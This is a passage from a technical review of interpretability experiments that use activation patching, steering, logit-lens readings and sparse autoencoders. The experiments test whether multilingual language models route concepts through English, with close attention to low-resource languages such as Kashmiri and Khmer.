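The remaining layers compute as usual. If the output now resembles the donor's in some respect, such as its language, the copied state carried that information and the later layers could use it. If nothing changes, the information may still be in the model, because later layers can recover it from positions the researcher did not change.

Lim and colleagues pushed prompts towards English by steering, which adds a vector to the model's state instead of replacing the state. Steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that it relies on that direction without steering, particularly when the added vector is large enough to push the state outside its normal range.

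Both methods add something to the model's intermediate representations. To show that the output depends on an English stage, an experiment would have to remove the English-like part of those representations and leave the rest unchanged.

### Changing the language without the concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied patching to word translation in Llama-2-7B. In one example, the task in the donor prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the task in the receiving prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. For 200 such pairs, they copied the state at the last position from the donor prompt to the receiving prompt, one layer at a time.

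| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

From layer 12, the copied state changed the output language but not the concept. The last position therefore holds the output language a few layers before it holds the concept. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, the language and concept changes overlapped more.

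*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds word order as a third component. In its main example, which uses Llama 3 8B, the receiving prompt is a request for "green car" in French, where the noun comes first, and the donor prompt is a request for "red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first. Without patching, the model writes *voiture* ("car"). With a state copied from layer 14 of the donor run, it writes *verte*, which is French for "green" but follows Dutch word order. With a state from layer 17 it writes the Dutch *groene* ("green"), and with one from layer 19 it writes *rode* ("red"). Word order changed first, then language, then concept in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, although the effect on word order alone was usually modest.

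The same paper reports lens readings that bear on literal translation. When Llama 3 translated the German for "the red apple" into French, the middle layers favoured "apple" over "red". When it translated from French into German, they favoured "red". The words were English, but their order already followed the target language. A model that first drafted an English phrase and then translated it would have started with "red" both times.

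One of the three models, mGPT, was trained on a balanced mixture of languages and showed no English in its middle layers, yet patching changed its output in the same sequence. So the sequence does not require an English stage that the lens can detect. All the languages in these tests, including Dutch, Turkish and Vietnamese, have a lot of text online.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

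To change the concept but keep the language, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated, and copied its states from a chosen layer onward. In the receiving run, the model then output the Chinese word for "book", as long as the copying started at layer 15 or earlier.

This would also work if every language had its own version of each concept and the model knew how to translate between them. To test this, they averaged the states from five donor prompts with different input and output languages. If each state is the sum of a shared concept part c and a language part l, then

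average = c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) ÷ 5

and the concept survives intact. If the concept parts differ by language, the average is a mixture that should be harder to translate. In fact, the average gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a single donor did. Averaging over prompts with the same two languages but different examples brought no improvement. The result held in five other models, including Aya-23-8B.

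This is good causal evidence for a shared concept space, but it doesn't show how closely that space is tied to English. If c lay close to the English word, averaging would leave it there. However, the input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The prompts contained no English words, so any English came from the model itself.

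The only low-resource language that they name for Llama-2 is Estonian. It appears in a side experiment where the model wrote French definitions of concepts from states averaged across Estonian, Korean, Japanese and Finnish, so the good definitions could have come from the other three languages.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging test with less common input languages, including Estonian, Finnish and Swahili. They used EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model. Estonian and Finnish each made up about 1% of its 4 trillion training tokens. That is around 40 billion tokens each, more than ten times the amount of German in Llama-2's training data. Swahili is the only low-resource language of the three, because the developers did not include it in the training data.

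Without patching, EuroLLM failed to translate most Swahili words. When the researchers replaced the states at the input word with averages from other languages, the input language mattered much less, though results for Swahili to English fluctuated more than the rest. This is consistent with the Swahili word failing to evoke the concept. Once the patch supplied the concept, the later steps could often work in a prompt full of Swahili examples. But the patch overwrites the Swahili word, so the experiment does not show how the model handles Swahili words it does understand.

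Körner and colleagues also compared the averages, which included no English prompts, with states from a prompt that only copied an English word. For English output, the English states worked best at first. For Russian and Chinese output, they worked no better than the averages, and sometimes worse. If concepts had to take an English form before the model could express them in Russian, the English states should have had an advantage.

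They then had native speakers examine the outputs and found that some of the improvement came from resolving ambiguous words and preventing copying, rather than from better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the unpatched model translated it as "avocado". Patching in the average, which included languages with separate words for the two meanings, produced the expected "attorney". Patching also stopped the model from copying French *tour* into English when the right answer was "tower". The same effects could explain some of the gain that Dumas and colleagues attributed to a cleaner concept.

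### English words and English steering vectors

Single-word tests mostly use nouns. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they used GPT-4o to check whether the words decoded from the model's layers included an English equivalent.

Nouns and verbs often passed through an English stage. In a French sentence about a boat, Llama-3.1-70B's layers decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French words, but no English equivalent appeared for *du* or *le*. Prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom passed through English in Llama or in Aya-23-35B. This result is more credible because stray function words such as "the" would have produced the opposite pattern.

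For Mandarin, the share of words with an English equivalent was 41% in Aya-23-35B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. Only Aya's developers list Chinese as a training language. However, the matching was fairly generous. The instructions to GPT-4o gave "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch *waarop* ("on which"), and the candidates came from many layers. Matching each word against the candidates for a different sentence would show how often words match by chance.

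Schut and colleagues used steering to test whether the English-like states affect what the model writes. For each of 72 words, such as "animal", they computed a vector by subtracting the average hidden state of contrasting sentences from the average hidden state of sentences containing the word. They made a separate vector for each language. While the model completed an open-ended prompt, they added the word's vector and a second vector that encouraged the desired output language. They counted a trial as a success if the sentence contained the target word and the model did not get stuck repeating itself.

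Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose content words in a space centred on English. At the least, the experiment shows that a vector made from English sentences can determine the content of a Dutch sentence.

The advantage of English over Dutch is harder to interpret, because it could arise without English having a special role in the computation. If both languages share one direction for "animal" and the model understands English sentences more reliably, the English vector would be a less noisy estimate of that direction and would steer better. Tokenization fits this explanation, since the test words averaged 1.39 tokens in English and 2.09 in Dutch with Llama's tokenizer. Vectors for the same word in different languages also had a cosine similarity of about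 0.8, which is consistent with a shared direction.

The EuroLLM results support this explanation, because vectors averaged over several non-English languages matched or beat English vectors in that model. A fair comparison would use an average of French, German and Mandarin vectors to steer Dutch output. A vector made from Yoruba sentences would probably be very noisy, so an English vector could easily steer Yoruba output better, whether or not the model processes Yoruba input through English. Schut and colleagues call Dutch and Chinese lower-resource, but they tested no language as low-resource as Yoruba or Telugu.

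### The same sentence in a good and a bad direction

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer include languages that the models handle badly. They look for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and poorly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B might translate a sentence correctly from Hindi into English but fail on the Kashmiri version. They then copy the model's internal state from the successful run into the failing one.

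They collected 22 pairs of translation directions, seven involving Kashmiri and five involving Khmer. Every prompt contained five solved examples and ended with the name of the output language and a colon. They overwrote only the state at that last position, one layer at a time, and only while the model chose its first output token.

A successful donor could help because it contains the meaning of the sentence or merely because it contains a clear instruction to write English. Four kinds of donor separate these possibilities:

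- The matched donor is the state from the successful translation of the same sentence.
- The shuffled donor comes from a successful translation of a different sentence.
- The mean donor is the average over all successful translations in that direction.
- The mean difference is the average successful state minus the average failing one. It is added to the receiving state and does not replace it.

Only the matched donor contains the meaning of the particular sentence. The researchers scored the results with chrF++, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference in short sequences of characters and words, on a scale from 0 to 100.

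In six pairs, the donor run translated into English and the receiving run translated into another language. Between layers 15 and 16 of Gemma, similarity to the English reference jumped with every donor. The gain over the unpatched run rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. Depending on the pair, 68% to 94% of outputs were in English. Since the shuffled donor worked as well as the matched one despite carrying the wrong sentence, the switch must depend on the language and not on the content.

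In seven other pairs, both runs produced output in the same language, so any gain had to come from content. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the translation score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. At layer 16, the two differed by only 0.43 points.

The same test on Belebele used questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in the other. Accuracy was 0.22 when the matched state was copied at layer 16 and 0.71 when it was copied at layer 17. With the shuffled donor, accuracy levelled off at about 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four choices. The 0.22 is therefore not evidence of partial understanding, because any disturbance to a set of wrong answers moves accuracy towards 0.25.

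The order was the same in the other two models.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content transfers | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Closely related target languages separate | 24 | 28 | 24 |

Llama's first two stages are less distinct because the switch was a gradual rise over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already had a slight advantage there.

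The Belebele result is probably weaker evidence of shared meaning than its size suggests. The answer is a single letter, and by layer 17 the donor state may already contain little more than "B", which the later layers can output whatever language the passage was in. Nepali and Khmer, the least-resourced of the receiving languages, also accounted for only 228 of the 943 questions for Gemma.

### From Hindi to Kashmiri

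The translation results are based much more on low-resource input. The seven pairs that test content copied states into runs on 1,403 sentences, of which 71% were in Kashmiri (738) or Khmer (258). The largest pair copied states from Hindi-to-English runs into 550 failing Kashmiri-to-English runs.

When the Hindi state improves such a run, the later layers have used a state computed from Hindi to write English, even though the surrounding prompt is in Kashmiri. These layers therefore don't need their input in a format specific to Kashmiri. The improvement also suggests that the Kashmiri run failed because the content was already missing or damaged at layer 17, which resembles Aya-23's trouble with Telugu words.

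The patching result does not show that Kashmiri sentences reach those layers in the same form as Hindi ones, because the patch discards the state computed from Kashmiri at that position and layer. Both runs also had to write English, and a model would be unlikely to keep separate layers for writing English after Hindi and after Kashmiri. Ravisankar and colleagues' earlier experiment, which copied English states into failed runs, has the same limitation because those states came from runs where the question was in English.

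Reversing the direction would be more informative. Researchers could take the states from Kashmiri sentences that Gemma translates well and copy them into failing runs in another language. If the content carried over, Kashmiri input would at least sometimes reach the shared form. The test also used Kashmiri in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, although most Kashmiri text is in a form of the Arabic script. The Hindi and Kashmiri prompts therefore shared many tokens, which could make their states more compatible than Hindi and Kashmiri states normally are.

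The pairs with English donors contain another hint about whether the model understood Kashmiri input. Of the 980 sentences in these pairs, 500 came from Kashmiri-to-Chinese runs. The shuffled and mean donors contained nothing specific to the sentence, so anything the resulting English text got right must have come from the receiving run's own input. If the Kashmiri runs produced reasonable English translations, the model had understood some of the Kashmiri. But any two English sentences share many short character sequences, and Qian and Scherrer give neither a baseline for unrelated sentences nor a separate score for Kashmiri.

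Kashmiri output is harder still to judge. The fastText classifier that labelled 91.8% of Gemma's Kashmiri translations as Hindi was lid.176, whose published list of 176 languages appears to omit Kashmiri. If so, it would have to give even perfect Kashmiri another label, and Hindi is a likely one for text in Devanagari. Running it on the human reference translations would show how much of the 91.8% comes from the classifier. The low quality scores suggest that the translations were poor, but they do not show that the output was Hindi.

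### How English the default is

Qian and Scherrer take the switch at layers 15 and 16 to mean that the model first prepares to write English by default and resolves the real target language later. However, the donor prompts in all six pairs ended with an instruction to write English. Getting English after copying that instruction into another run shows that the instruction is present and effective at that layer, but not that the model prepares to write English on its own when asked for Chinese.

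The contrast with other languages is a better argument. Donors prompted for a language other than English changed the output less often than English donors did, and mostly only at layers 22 to 24. A Chinese donor switched the output in 44% of Khmer runs, and a Swedish donor did so in only 12% of Norwegian Nynorsk runs.

Several details weaken this contrast. The paper describes the early group as "high-resource Latin", and the only other pair that fits this description is the one with a German donor. Russian and Ukrainian donors also took over at layer 17 when the receiving run was supposed to write Kashmiri. An early switch may therefore depend on how strong the donor's language is compared with the one it replaces.

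A simpler possible explanation for the low Swedish figure is that the patch affects only the first output token, and Swedish and Nynorsk sentences often begin with the same word. After that, the model can return to Nynorsk because the prompt still specifies it. The same problem applies to Russian and Ukrainian.

The layer at which the target language appears also differs between experiments on similar models.

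| Experiment | Model | Language changes | Concept or content changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 12 (Chinese to Italian) | about 16 |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Llama 3 8B | 17 (French to Dutch) | 19 |
| *Language Defaults Before Content* | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 (to English), 24 (between related languages) | 14 |

All three models have 32 layers. In the first two experiments, which measured only the next token, a language other than English took effect before the content did. In the third, which measured whole sentences and used closely related languages, the language took effect ten layers after the content. The late target stage may therefore be partly due to the language pairs and the scoring method.

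Qian and Scherrer also checked the same prompts with the logit lens, without intervening on the model. When Gemma translated from English to Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens was at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The probability of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24. This is consistent with the model selecting the written form late. But all the readings they describe come from prompts with English input, so this evidence has the same weakness as the English function words in the opening section.

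Their collection includes pairs that avoid this problem. In one, the donor run translates Russian into German and the receiving run translates Kashmiri into Chinese, so neither translates to or from English. If patching such a pair at layers 16 to 23 sometimes produced English, that would be much stronger evidence that the model defaults to English. Their classifier had a category for outputs in neither target language, but they do not report how many of those outputs were English.

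### Positions and directions left untouched

Patching one position also leaves most of the prompt unchanged. The Kashmiri words keep their original states, which the model can use at every later layer and for every later token. Qian and Scherrer patched the input sentence, but only in pairs where both runs had the same input, and it made no difference. This result is weak evidence about Kashmiri, where the donor's input would be different. Qian and Scherrer warn that a failed patch does not mean the signal is absent from the model.

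Their last experiment shows that information can be decodable from the hidden states without having much effect on the output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a sum of a small number of directions, called features. At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the difference between related target languages such as Nynorsk and Swedish, but adding or removing the features they selected for those languages had almost no effect on which one the model wrote. For the switch to English, the full vector changed most outputs, but 50 features captured only about half of it, and steering with selected features left the language unchanged.

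To run the corresponding test on the English stage, researchers could remove a direction instead of adding one. In a Telugu-to-Chinese run that gives the right answer, they could erase the part of each middle state that points towards "flower" and check whether 花 becomes less likely. As a control, they could erase the direction of an unrelated English word. If both erasures had the same effect, the English reading would be a by-product of where concepts lie in the model's internal space. None of these experiments includes this comparison, for Telugu or any other language.
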